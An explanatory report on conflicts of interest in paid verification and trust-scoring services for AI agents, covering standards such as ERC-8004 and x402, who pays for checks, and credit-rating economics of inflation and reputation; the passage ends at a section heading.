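# Conflicts of interest in paid verification services that AI agents rely on

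## What are verification services for AI agents, and how does an agent use one?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, buying services and taking actions. A person might use one to book a trip, and a firm might use one to reorder packaging whenever stock runs low. In doing this work, agents deal with unfamiliar businesses, tools and other agents, such as a shop they have never used, a tool published last week, or another firm's agent that offers to do a job for a fee. Verification services issue judgements about them so that an agent, or a shop that an agent approaches, can decide whether to go ahead.

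Any service that sells or issues such a judgement is a *verifier*, whether the judgement concerns an agent, a tool, a dataset, a claim or a finished piece of work. The *relying party* is the agent, or the person or firm behind it, that acts on the verdict. The *rated party* is the person, firm, agent or product that the verdict is about. These roles are specific to each verdict. In a single purchase, the shop may check the buyer's agent while the buyer's agent checks the shop.

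A verifier has a *conflict of interest* when it gains from a particular verdict whether or not the evidence supports it. The usual cause is money, since whoever pays for a check may benefit more from a pass than a fail. A verifier with a conflict can still report honestly. Verifiers without one also make careless errors, but those fall in both directions and partly cancel, whereas errors caused by a conflict favor the payer and accumulate when an agent uses the same service thousands of times.

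### Finding and calling a tool

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs other software to turn that text into actions. Much of that software now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic. A tool's owner runs an MCP server, which sends each agent that connects a list of available tools, with a description of each tool and its inputs. The model picks a tool and writes a request, the server carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. The descriptions come from the tool's owner, though. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, note that MCP and Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between agents, define how two parties communicate but leave trust to whoever builds on them.

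An agent can find a server by looking in a *registry*, a directory of agents, tools or skills. A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase operates a registry called the CDP Bazaar for web services that charge per request. Each entry gives an address, a price and an account to pay. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 25,411 listings there in June 2026. A listing does not guarantee that a service is working. When they sent one request to each of the 910 hosts whose listings take payment on Base, the blockchain where most of this trade happens, only 474 answered with a live demand for payment.

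### Kinds of check

The most basic check identifies the agent. It is called "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks run, and it establishes which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web's traffic, uses a check of this sort called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator registers a public key, the agent signs its requests with the matching private key, and the receiving site tests the signature against the registered key. This check is useful, but it doesn't prove that the caller is an AI model or that its operator is honest. A plain script can use an authenticated identity as easily as an AI model can, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, and a fraudster can register a key too.

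A *trust score* compresses what a verifier knows about an agent or service into one number. The credit bureau Experian announced such a product, Agent Trust, on 30 April 2026. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), a consumer first enrols, which links the person, the device and the authorised agents in Experian's registry. Each registered agent has a score that changes with its behaviour. When the agent tries to buy headphones, for example, Experian issues a token that confirms the consumer's identity and rates the risk of fraud, and the merchant uses the token to decide whether to accept the purchase. The merchant is therefore the relying party, and the shopper's agent is the rated party. Experian gave no prices.

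Security scanners look for danger in the code itself. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 377 problem reports from public agent-software projects. The largest group, with 118 reports, was missing safeguards. One tool server would run any command an agent passed to it without checking the input, and another wrote login credentials into its logs. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments, publishes a proposed standard for such scans called ERC-8126. Under it, a provider tests an agent's program code for known weaknesses, its web address for security holes and its wallet against databases of known threats, among other things. The provider gives each test a risk score from 0 to 100 and averages the scores.

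Averaging the scores is a doubtful choice. An agent with four scores of 5 and one of 95 averages 23, which is rated "Moderate", although the 95 may reflect a flaw that could let someone empty the buyer's account. Only the holder of the rated agent's wallet gets the detailed results, and a provider can choose whether to publish the overall score. Scanners for skills also need to check written instructions, because these can do harm just as scripts can.

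Validators check completed work. In the public discussion thread on *ERC-8004*, a standard for agents on Ethereum, the developers of AgentChain describe how their system does this for computing jobs. The customer deposits the payment in escrow. The worker locks up collateral and returns a result, which any onlooker can dispute for a limited time. A dispute starts a procedure that narrows the disagreement to a single step of the computation (11 rounds are enough for four billion steps), and checking that step shows who was right. The loser forfeits the deposit. Money put at risk this way is called a *stake*. Verifiers can also post one, and they lose it if their verdict proves wrong. The method suits work that gives the same answer when another machine reruns it. It is much less clear how the method would settle whether a market report was any good.

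The remaining kind is data and fact-checking feeds, which people are less likely to think of as verifiers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that has an offer of work and pays a better-informed agent for a summary of conditions elsewhere, to judge whether the price is fair. The summary serves as a check on the offer. Real feeds already fail. Jin and colleagues collected a report about a tool server for the prediction market Polymarket that returned old market data in place of current data. An agent that traded on those figures would have no sign that they were out of date.

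### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an importer's agent has to buy a $40 translation of a safety manual. A correct translation is worth $100 to the importer, and a faulty one is worth nothing and costs another $60 in reprints and returned goods. The agent searches a registry and finds a seller. It then asks a verifier for the seller's trust score, perhaps for a small fee, and compares the score with a threshold that the importer has set. The agent buys the translation if the score is above the threshold, and otherwise tries the next seller or refers the decision to a person.

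If an agent buys verification, it may well pay by x402, a protocol for charging per web request. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, has long had a status code 402, "Payment Required", that almost nobody used. According to the documentation of Polygon, a blockchain network, the agent requests the resource and the server replies with code 402 and its terms. The agent signs an authorisation for the amount and resends the request with the signature. The server checks the signature and settles the payment, usually through a *facilitator*, a company that submits the transfer to the blockchain. Then the server returns the resource with a receipt. The exchange takes two round trips and needs no account or contract. The money is usually USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. USDC's issuer, Circle, stresses that x402 only negotiates payment and leaves open how the money moves. Coinbase lets sellers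 charge a fixed price, or take an authorisation up to a maximum and settle only what the buyer used.

A wrong verdict does its damage at the threshold step, when the agent decides whether to buy. The importer loses money at the next step, because the agent pays before anyone has seen the translation. With these figures, the purchase breaks even when the chance of a good translation is 62.5%. Suppose the true chance is 50%, so the purchase loses $20 on average, but the verifier's score leads the agent to treat it as 80%. The agent then calculates an average gain of $28 and pays. When the translation turns out bad, the importer is down $100, the seller has $40, and the verifier still has its fee. The facilitator can't help because it only relays the payment to the seller and never returns funds, as Ling and colleagues explain. With card payments, a buyer can dispute a charge because a card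 network sits between the two sides. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) points out that agent trade loses this kind of middleman.

A verdict that is too harsh also costs money if it puts an honest seller's score below the threshold. Most of the loss falls on the seller, who misses a $40 sale, though the importer pays more elsewhere or goes without. Because the sale never happens, there is no record to show that the score was wrong.

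Sellers face risks too. Jin and colleagues found a handful of reports of payment software that ran a paid job without completing the payment, or kept finished work available after the payment had failed. Projects responded by blocking delivery until the money arrives. This is sensible, but it leaves the buyer with the risk of bad work, so the buyer's checks beforehand matter more. Escrow like AgentChain's would shift some of that risk back to the seller, but would add a delay.

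### What the standards fix and what they leave open

Unlike the 62.5% in the example, a trust score is not necessarily a probability, and what a score of 0.7 means depends on who calculated it. Two attempts at a common format for trust signals leave it to others to define what a score means.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed the first of them in August 2025, as three registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where no single company controls the records. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its name, its abilities and the addresses where others can reach it. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from any client except the agent's owner and operators. Clients post a number about the agent, with a couple of tags and a link to a longer review, which can include an x402 receipt. The registry computes no official score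 because, as Singh explains, contributors to the discussion argued that a single number would invite monopoly and gaming. Services that read the feedback are supposed to weigh it as they see fit.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of finished work. The owner or operator of the agent being rated chooses the validator and points it to the work, and the validator returns a number from 0 to 100 and, optionally, a link to evidence. The version of the standard that Ethereum publishes leaves the validator's incentives and any penalty for a false answer to whatever scheme the validator belongs to. Unlike the other two registries, this one isn't in service. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), a developer reference, listed it only on test networks in April 2026. Singh reports that by September its designers had withdrawn it for rework, while the other two were running on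 more than twenty networks.

ERC-8004 standardises where a score is recorded and what form it takes, but leaves it to the market to determine who does the scoring, what method they use and who pays.

Hood (2026) takes a similar approach in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST), which covers trust scores for a proposed agent protocol called AGTP. The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is an early draft by a single author, and the task force has not adopted it. The version of 30 October 2026 expires in May 2027. Hood defines a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means no trust and 0.5 is neutral. A new agent should start between 0.4 and 0.6. The issuer signs the score together with the time it was calculated, and whoever relies on the score should check the signature, the score's age and whether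 they recognise the issuer.

Some of the detail looks unfinished. Hood recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when an agent makes a purchase, and that issuers refresh the scores of trading agents at least every five minutes. An issuer that refreshed scores only every five minutes would have a recent enough score about a tenth of the time.

Each issuer sets its own scoring formula, which Hood treats as the issuer's intellectual property and a "competitive differentiator", so two issuers may legitimately give the same agent different scores. He models issuers on consumer credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax, which are a different business from bond-rating agencies. He recommends that issuers publish their methods, rely on observed behaviour, and let a low mark on a critical item pull down the whole score, which would avoid the averaging problem in ERC-8126. These recommendations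 are not binding, and each relying party sets its own threshold.

A threshold of 0.7 can therefore be strict for one issuer's scores and lax for another's. The signature doesn't help, since it proves only who issued the score and that nobody has altered it since. An issuer with a conflict of interest would sign its scores the same way. Hood concedes that a compromised issuer could give any score to any agent and that the protocol could not prevent it. He suggests comparing several issuers and keeping public logs of the scores.

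### How much agent commerce is real?

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records in the ERC-8004 registries on 3 August 2026. They also counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, averaging about five and a half cents. Most of the identities seem to be placeholders. Xiong and colleagues found that by mid-May only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one service address. They also found that coordinated accounts wrote much of the feedback. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, reports that agents rarely rate other agents.

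Ling and colleagues studied payments much more closely. They examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026, a total of 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million. Fake payments are hard to spot because real agents also show the usual signs (round-the-clock activity, identical tiny amounts, many wallets with one source of funds). So the researchers checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets, grouping wallets mainly by who first funded them.

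| Class | What the payment record shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer and payee are one wallet, or the money circulates in a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | The payer and payee are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

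The largest block of fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within the same two seconds. In the internal class, one operator used 337 wallets to make 31.6 million payments into a single account, and 98% of the $415,765 received went straight back to the wallet that had funded the 337. Public rankings of x402 services go by the number of payments, which gives operators a reason to make fictitious ones, and facilitators were covering the transaction fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments. The largest sustained fall in the series came when the dominant facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, though some operators were winding down at about the same time.

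At least $187,861 went from apparently unconnected payers to a service that the Coinbase catalogue names, and at most $20.3 million was not provably fictitious, which is between about $670 and $72,000 a day. The upper figure includes every payment in the internal class. That is generous but defensible, since a platform that holds wallets for real customers would leave the same trace. The lower figure could be too low because it relies on one catalogue. Either way, the number of payments doesn't measure adoption. Jin and colleagues report about 388,000 payments a day for the summer, compared with roughly 145,500 a day in the first half of the year. They did not test who controlled the wallets, so the rise could be new customers or another operator's campaign.

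Neither study covers agents that pay by card, the trade Visa, Mastercard and Experian are preparing for, so the total size of agent commerce is unknown. The x402 result matters to verifiers because it weakens Singh's otherwise reasonable advice to give more weight to reviews that come with a payment receipt. A receipt shows only that money moved from one wallet to another, and on Base the same operator often controlled both.

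## Who pays these services?

In the translation example, the importer's agent paid a small fee for the seller's trust score, but someone else could have paid. The seller might buy a score to show to customers, the registry might pay to have its own listings checked, or a card network might include the check in the price of a payment. The seller wants a high score, the registry wants a long catalogue, and the network wants the payment to go through. The importer has the strongest reason to want an accurate score, because it loses $100 if the translation is bad.

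### The rated party pays

In a *rated-party-pays* model, the person or firm being rated buys the verdict. The security scans in ERC-8126 seem to work this way. The fee rules that Ethereum publishes for these scans let a scanning company charge but require it to disclose the fee first. They don't specify who pays, but in the notes on signatures, the agent's owner authorises both the scan and the payment. An owner wants a low risk score and can choose among competing scanners. An owner who gets a 45 ("Elevated") from one scanner can pay another and show customers only the better result. The rules allow this because publishing a score is optional.

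Agent Certified, a website that assesses firms running AI agents, sells its assessments at published rates to any firm with at least one agent in production. Insurers may rely on the resulting file, so an insurer could price a policy using an assessment that the insured firm paid for and wanted to do well on.

Sometimes the rated party pays through a deduction from its earnings. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for jobs between agents. The client puts the price in escrow, the worker submits the result, and an *evaluator* approves or rejects it. Approval releases the money to the worker, and rejection returns it to the client. The platform may take a percentage, but only when the evaluator approves, so the fee comes out of the worker's pay. RNWY, a site that publishes trust scores for agents, describes an add-on that also gives the evaluator a share of the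 released payment. An evaluator on those terms is paid only for approving, which is a conflict of interest whoever supplied the money.

Crapis and colleagues also let the client act as evaluator. This reverses the bias, because a client that rejects the work gets its money back even though it must see the work to judge it.

Running a verification service costs money, and if the people who look up scores pay nothing, the most likely customers are the developers who register agents. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in September 2026, proposed letting any shop or platform look up an agent's score free, without logging in. Developers have a lot to gain from a good score. Under Sharif's rules, an agent that moves from 59 to 60 points may spend up to $1,000 in one payment instead of $100, once it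 has been at the lower level for 14 days.

### Credit bureaus are not bond rating agencies

Firms that score agents like to compare themselves to credit bureaus. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* applies the comparison to much of the field, including Experian and the payments company Nuvei, which has announced a registry with its own risk scores. The comparison fits some of these firms better than others, because two quite different kinds of institution judge whether borrowers will pay.

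A credit bureau, such as Experian, Equifax or TransUnion, collects records of how people and firms have paid their debts. It sells reports mainly to lenders, who use them to decide on loans. The borrower doesn't choose the bureau and usually doesn't pay it. A bond rating agency, such as Moody's or S&P, grades debt that companies and governments sell to investors. The seller, called the *issuer*, usually picks the agency and pays for the grade, which investors can see free. The bond market calls this rated-party-pays arrangement *issuer-pays*. A few agencies charge investors instead, and the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, requires agencies to mark each fee schedule as issuer-pays or investor-pays.

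The two arrangements put different people at risk. A credit bureau has little reason to flatter a borrower, but it also loses little business by treating one unfairly. A rating agency can lose a customer by being strict, while the investors who suffer from a generous rating don't pay the agency.

Hood's AGTP-TRUST borrows the credit bureau model. In his comparison the agent is the borrower, and whoever relies on its score is the lender. He invites the existing bureaus to become scorers, partly because they already have procedures for disputing and correcting a score. The fit is looser than he suggests, though. As Hood defines it, the body that signs an agent's score also vouches for the identity of top-tier agents when they register. If that body charges for registration, its customers are the agents it scores, which puts it closer to Moody's position than to Experian's. (Hood calls this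 body the "issuer". In bond markets the issuer is the rated party, so the same word refers to opposite sides of the deal.)

### iAgentFi, a ratings bureau that has rated nobody

iAgentFi's *A credit bureau for autonomous agents* is the website of a small venture that plans to grade AI agents. Despite the title, the business copies Moody's and S&P. Anyone may see a rating free, and the rated agent's owner pays for it. Grades run from AAA to D and combine four judgements, on how safely the agent holds money, how capable it is, how it has performed so far, and how much it depends on other services that might fail. iAgentFi criticises rival scorers for being "funded by the people being scored", and in the very next sentence it announces that it will charge the people it scores.

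The firm proposes several rules to limit the conflict of interest in grading its own clients. It promises to publish its method and take criticism of it before grading anyone. A committee would decide each grade, and an outside panel would audit a sample every year. The firm would hold no shares, tokens or advisory roles in the agents it grades, and it promises to downgrade paying clients when the method calls for it. Its first grades would be unpaid and would cover the 20 agents holding the most money, so that it could show some independence before it had any customers.

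A client can respond to preliminary findings before the committee meets and can withdraw before publication. If a client withdraws, iAgentFi may still publish the grade, labelled as unsolicited. Using this power would make it harder for clients to collect several opinions and keep the best, but it would also annoy the customers iAgentFi needs.

iAgentFi's fee looks like a weakness because it rises with the agent's complexity and with the assets that the rating covers. The firm hopes that lenders and insurers will begin using its ratings in 2027. If they do, a good grade should bring an agent more money to manage, which would raise the next fee. The firm would then have a reason to be generous even to a client who wasn't thinking of leaving. There is also no regulator checking this. iAgentFi states that it isn't an NRSRO, a rating agency registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission,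 and that its grades are not credit ratings under US securities law.

As of June 2026, the bureau had graded no agents. The only grade on its site was a sample A for an invented agent. Its roadmap scheduled the 20 unpaid ratings for the third quarter of the year and the first paid one for the fourth. It had not announced any members of its outside panel. The case illustrates how a bureau of this kind might work, but it is not evidence that one has found customers. The site's count of 106,996 registered agents overstates demand, since most registrations on these registries lack even a valid file.

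### The relying party pays

Experian's Agent Trust comes closest to a real credit bureau for agents. The product's web page, *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, offers businesses that receive orders from agents a way to approve the agents they know and block those they can't verify. This is the *relying-party-pays* model, in which those who use a verdict buy it. PPC Land noted that the launch announcement named no merchant or AI platform where the product was already working, so it is safer to call the service announced than established.

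A merchant has fairly good reasons to want accurate scores, because it loses money both on fraudulent orders and on honest orders it turns away. The shopper and the developer of the shopper's agent have less influence. The page promises shoppers "visibility and control" and promises merchants a record to use in disputes, but it does not describe how a developer could contest a low score.

A buyer can also pay to have a seller tested. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, the operators of a review service called Sentinel describe a product in which Sentinel hires an agent for a trial job, pays it, evaluates the result and sends the buyer a report. The buyer is considering hiring the agent, so it has no reason to want a flattering report. However, testing a $40 translator costs about $40 plus Sentinel's fee, which makes sense for an importer with fifty manuals to translate but not for an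 importer with one.

### A platform or payment network pays

In the *third-party-pays* model, the payer is neither the rated party nor the one relying on the verdict. A registry that vets its own listings is a simple case. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites Coinbase's CDP Bazaar as an example of a curated registry and criticises the method for making everyone depend on one company's judgement and on how much its reviewers can get through. The vetting can't be very demanding, since about half of the hosts that researchers tried there in June failed to answer with a live demand for payment. A registry benefits from a long catalogue because sellers attract buyers, and a bad listing hurts the registry only if buyers blame it.

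Payment networks bundle the check with the payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants confirm that an agent is legitimate and authorized to buy, and both Visa and Mastercard issue their own payment tokens to agents. Merchants presumably cover the cost through ordinary card fees, as neither company's partners give a separate price for the check. Networks earn money on completed purchases, while the merchant or the bank that issued the card usually bears the loss from fraud, so networks have some reason to favor approval. A network that approved too much fraud would eventually lose merchants, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

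In *Agentic commerce needs a trust layer no one owns*, Mehta, an executive at the payment processor Worldpay, describes a second bias. He complains that an agent verified by one network isn't recognized by merchants that use another. The networks' checks thus reward agents for staying on one network's system, whether or not the networks intend this. Mehta wants open standards for identity, with competition over scoring. Worldpay scores agents across all the merchants it serves and would gain from any standard that a single network doesn't control. Mehta is therefore not a neutral source, though I find no reason to think he is wrong about the fragmentation.

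### Verifiers put up a stake

Some schemes replace part of the fee with a penalty. In AgentChain's system for checking computing jobs, the loser of a dispute forfeits its deposit and the winner collects both deposits, according to a post by the developers on Ethereum's discussion forum. An outsider who challenges a result therefore earns money by finding mistakes and has a reason to look for as many as possible. This bias is fairly healthy wherever a computer can settle who was right, because a false accusation costs the accuser its own deposit.

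Stakes do less when a verdict is a matter of judgement, as most are. A trial market called Agent Settlement Protocol, built on ERC-8183, uses the usual design. Its developers explain in the *ERC-8183* discussion that evaluators deposit tokens, which they can lose for bad verdicts. A lottery weighted by deposit size assigns the jobs, so a client can't pick a friendly evaluator. One evaluator, AHM, reported in the same discussion in April 2026 that it had staked 100 of the project's VRT tokens and gone live on a test network. When the developers relaunched the market in May, they dropped the staking requirement while they prepared for an outside audit. The new version used imitation dollars, so evaluators could not yet lose real money over a verdict.

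The developers concede that the possible loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. Staking also involves token holders, who have no role in fee-based schemes. If evaluators must buy a project's token to work, existing holders profit from that demand whether or not the verdicts are any good. Those holders would prefer many evaluators, many jobs and few embarrassing penalties.

### A public or charitable body pays

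Universities and consumer groups fund a little of this work. The AI Agent Index (2025), hosted on an MIT website, documents the design and safety features of 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, an American non-profit known for testing products, run *Loyal Agents*, a project to make agents act in the consumer's interest. These sponsors don't earn more when an agent passes, but they may well prefer findings that attract attention, and Consumer Reports presumably leans towards strictness on behalf of consumers.

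The greater difficulty is coverage. A reference work on 30 agents is valuable to a policymaker, but the importer's agent can't use it to judge a translator it found this morning. An index based on developers' answers also depends on the cooperation of the firms it describes.

### What a check costs

Very few verifiers publish prices, and the clearest terms belong to services that are not yet in real use.

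| Service | Who pays | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8126 scans | The agent's owner | Each scanner sets its own fee and discloses it beforehand |
| iAgentFi ratings | The rated agent's owner | Planned schedule in USDC, with no amounts |
| Experian Agent Trust | Merchants and other businesses | No price; buyers fill in a contact form |
| Sharif's trust lookups | Not specified | Free, with a suggested limit of 120 a minute per internet address |
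| Agent Settlement Protocol (trial) | The job's escrow | A fixed fee per evaluation, 80% to the evaluator and 20% to the project's treasury |

Experian usually quotes prices to each buyer individually. In a pricing document for UK public bodies, Experian (2026) keeps its prices valid for 90 days and reserves the right to negotiate terms.

The trial market had to change its fee because agents buy such small things. It first charged 0.5%, which is half a cent on a one-dollar job, and the evaluator got four-tenths of a cent of that. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, the developers describe replacing the percentage with a fixed fee, capped at the value of the job. The cap keeps the fee from exceeding the budget, but the worker would get nothing for a job worth less than the fixed fee.

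In a study done at Circle, Ramji and colleagues found a median payment of one cent among 66 million x402 payments between March and August 2026. They note that evaluators may set minimums such as $1.00. In the translation example, if half of all translators are good, the importer is better off not buying without a check. A perfect check would let it buy only from the good ones and gain $60 half of the time, so a check is worth at most $30 on a $40 purchase. Scaled down to a one-cent purchase, the same perfect check is worth three-quarters of a cent, far less than a $1.00 minimum.

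The relying-party-pays model is especially hard to sustain for small, one-off purchases. An agent that makes thousands of purchases from one seller can spread the cost of a check over all of them, but an agent buying once for a cent cannot. Agents making such small purchases will probably rely on verdicts that somebody else has bought, unless they can do without a paid verifier. Ramji and colleagues suggest instead ranking sellers by the payments of other buyers who use the same services as the buyer asking. No one has to commission a verdict, but a brand-new buyer or seller gets no rating.

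### Income besides the fee

A verifier can have a conflict of interest that its fee schedule doesn't show, because verifiers often sell other things to the same customers. Experian (2026) lists marketing services and help with lending decisions among its lines of work, so a large merchant that buys Agent Trust may be worth more to Experian for its other contracts than for Agent Trust. Moody's sells lending professionals the *Scorecard Agent for Private Credit*, an AI product that produces indicative credit assessments using the methods of Moody's own rating arm. A firm that sells both ratings and software has to keep its ratings independent of its software customers.

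Consulting is the more awkward sideline, because a scanner that finds a flaw in an agent could sell the owner advice on fixing it, then scan again and approve its own work. This seems plausible under ERC-8126, where only the holder of the agent's wallet sees the detailed findings, but I know of no documented case among agent verifiers. Advertising raises a similar problem, since a directory can sell prominent placement to the firms it assesses. In a policy dated 2026, Agent Certified states that nobody pays for placement or favourable coverage on its site. Its publisher, Future Proof Intelligence, also runs four sister publications.

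Investors in these services are harder to identify. iAgentFi accuses some rival scorers of taking money from funds that also own the agents being scored, and argues that such a scorer would never downgrade one of those agents. It doesn't name the rivals, and its own home page doesn't name its backers. The accusation is plausible because the industry is young and the same few funds invest in much of it, but readers can't check it from the published fee terms.

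Some verifiers belong to companies with a stake in the market they judge. Cloudflare enforces agent checks for the websites behind its network and also sells tools for building agents. In Experian's announcement, its strategy chief calls Cloudflare "the best place to build and secure agents". A developer who builds elsewhere might reasonably wonder whether Cloudflare's tool business influences its checks. Sharif's draft has a smaller version of the problem. Sharif presents it as a neutral standard, but its diagram labels the trust authority "AgentPass", Sharif's own product.

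## How can the way a verifier is paid make it less reliable?

A seller can get a better score than it deserves in two ways. The verifier may raise the score to win or keep the seller's business, or the seller may collect several honest scores and show buyers only the best. Economists worked out both routes in detail after 2008, when they were trying to explain the collapse of so many top-rated mortgage investments. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) calls the first *rating inflation* and the second *rating shopping*. Rating shopping can mislead buyers even when every grade is unbiased.

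### When a false pass pays

Suppose a verifier certifies translation agents. It charges $2,000 and collects only when the applicant passes. One applicant does badly in the tests. The verifier can report that and earn nothing, or issue the certificate anyway and take the money. If buyers later discover the deception, they will ignore its certificates, and it will lose the profit it expected to make from them. With *f* for the fee, *p* for the chance of getting caught and *V* for the lost profit, a false pass pays when

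*f* > *pV*

Suppose *V* is $50,000. If the chance of getting caught is 3%, the expected loss is $1,500, which is less than the $2,000 fee, so the verifier gains by passing the bad translator. At 4% the expected loss equals the fee, and above that the verifier does better by being honest.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, prove a version of this for bond-rating agencies. An agency in their model can misjudge a bond, so *p* is the chance that its bad verdict was right times the chance that a bad bond defaults. They also assume that investors can tell, after a default, whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, which they concede is "somewhat extreme".

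The problem would be even more extreme in an agent market. Suppose a verifier knowingly certifies a bad translation. The verifier is caught only if the translation causes visible trouble (say a 40% chance), the buyer connects the trouble with the certificate (25%), and somebody shows that the verifier knew (30%). The chance of all three is 3%. If verifiers had to publish their test results with each certificate, the chance of showing that the verifier knew might rise to 50%. The overall chance would then be 5%, enough to keep this verifier honest.

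The condition doesn't include the importer's losses. A verifier that cares only about its own profit has the same reason to cheat whether the certificate misleads one buyer or a thousand, except that misleading a thousand makes discovery more likely.

Strictly, *f* is the difference between what the verifier earns from a pass and what it earns from a fail. If it charged $1,500 for the tests whatever the result, and another $500 for a certificate issued only after a pass, *f* would be $500 and honesty would be more profitable at any *p* above 1%. Bond rating agencies charge somewhat similarly. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of the theory, describes one fee for the assessment and another if the issuer wants the rating published.

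Large customers, however, make false passes harder to deter. Suppose a client has nine good agents and one bad one, and will take all ten to a rival if the bad one fails. The verifier now earns $20,000 from a single false pass, so *p* would have to exceed 40% to deter it. Bolton and colleagues likewise conclude that agencies have more reason to inflate ratings for large or repeat issuers.

### When reputation isn't enough

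Rating agencies have long answered such worries by arguing that their reputation (*V*) is their main asset and that no single fee is worth risking it. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, calls this the reputation defense. It can be correct, but only if *V* is large compared with the fee and a bad rating has a fair chance of being discovered.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this defense in a formal model and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. The numbers above help explain why. If the verifier also runs simple identity checks worth another $50,000 in future profit, and a scandal would destroy that business too, *V* rises to $100,000 and honesty pays at any *p* above 2%. By this argument, Experian, which has large businesses outside agent scoring,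 has more to lose from a bad agent score than iAgentFi, which plans to rely on ratings for its income. Other income helps only if a scandal would reduce it, and consulting sold to the rated parties raises *f* as well as *V*.

An agency that depends on complex products is sometimes too lax in their model, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates its ratings every time. A respected agency can charge more because its passes are worth more to sellers, so it has more to gain from inflating. If our verifier became well regarded and raised its fee to $3,000, it would stay honest only at a *p* above 6%, unless *V* rose as well. *V* normally rises with reputation, but it may not keep pace with the fee. Bolton and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which an agency earns a reputation with accurate ratings and then profits from that reputation by inflating them.

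A seller gains from an inflated verdict only if some buyers believe it. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the rating agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value, such as a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on the results. Suppose 200 buyers look up the bad translator while its certificate is valid, and only the trusting ones pay the $40. If 10% are trusting, the certificate brings in $800. The translator won't pay more than that for it, which is too little to cover the verifier's expected loss of $1,500 from a false pass. If 25% are trusting, the certificate brings in $2,000, and the verifier issues the false pass. An agent that buys whenever a score exceeds a fixed threshold is a trusting buyer, however capable its model is.

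Booms make this worse because trusting buyers become more common and failures become rarer. The effect on *V* depends on timing. The verifier has more to lose at the start of a boom, when it expects years of growing profit, than near the end. If our verifier came to expect only $20,000 of future profit, a 5% chance of getting caught would cost it $1,000 on average, and it would take the $2,000. *Ratings Quality Over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, adds the market for analysts to the factors that vary with the cycle and change the value of a reputation.

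Staff may also care less about *V* than the firm does, because they may leave before a problem is discovered. Lynch quotes a December 2006 email in which a manager at a major agency, writing about the market for bundled debt that the manager's group rated, hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". If half of all discoveries come after the person responsible has left, a 5% risk of discovery for the firm is only a 2.5% risk for that person.

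Some economists are more optimistic. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay. They accept that buyers of ratings can hide the bad ones, and they focus on regulators' reliance on ratings. Jeon and Lovo's survey takes a middle position, listing conditions under which reputation works, including a modest extra fee for a good rating and fairly reliable information at the agency. Whether a given verifier meets those conditions depends on the sizes of *f*, *p* and *V*, and few agent verifiers have been running long enough for anyone to estimate those values.

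Even a verifier that cares only about its reputation can give useless verdicts. Jeon and Lovo review a model by Mariano in which an agency wants to look accurate but isn't sure of its own tests. Suppose 950 of 1,000 sellers are good, and a verifier's test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the verifier reports its test results, it judges 800 sellers correctly. If it ignores the test and passes everyone, it judges 950 correctly, so its record looks better, but buyers learn nothing. This may not matter much for a $40 translation, but it matters a great deal if the 50 bad sellers offer skills that steal login details.

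A verifier can also have one reputation with sellers and another with buyers. Sellers often know the faults in their own work, so they notice sooner than buyers which verifiers pass bad work. In a model by Frenkel, also in the survey, an agency gains by being known as lenient among sellers while still looking strict to investors.

### Shopping among honest verifiers

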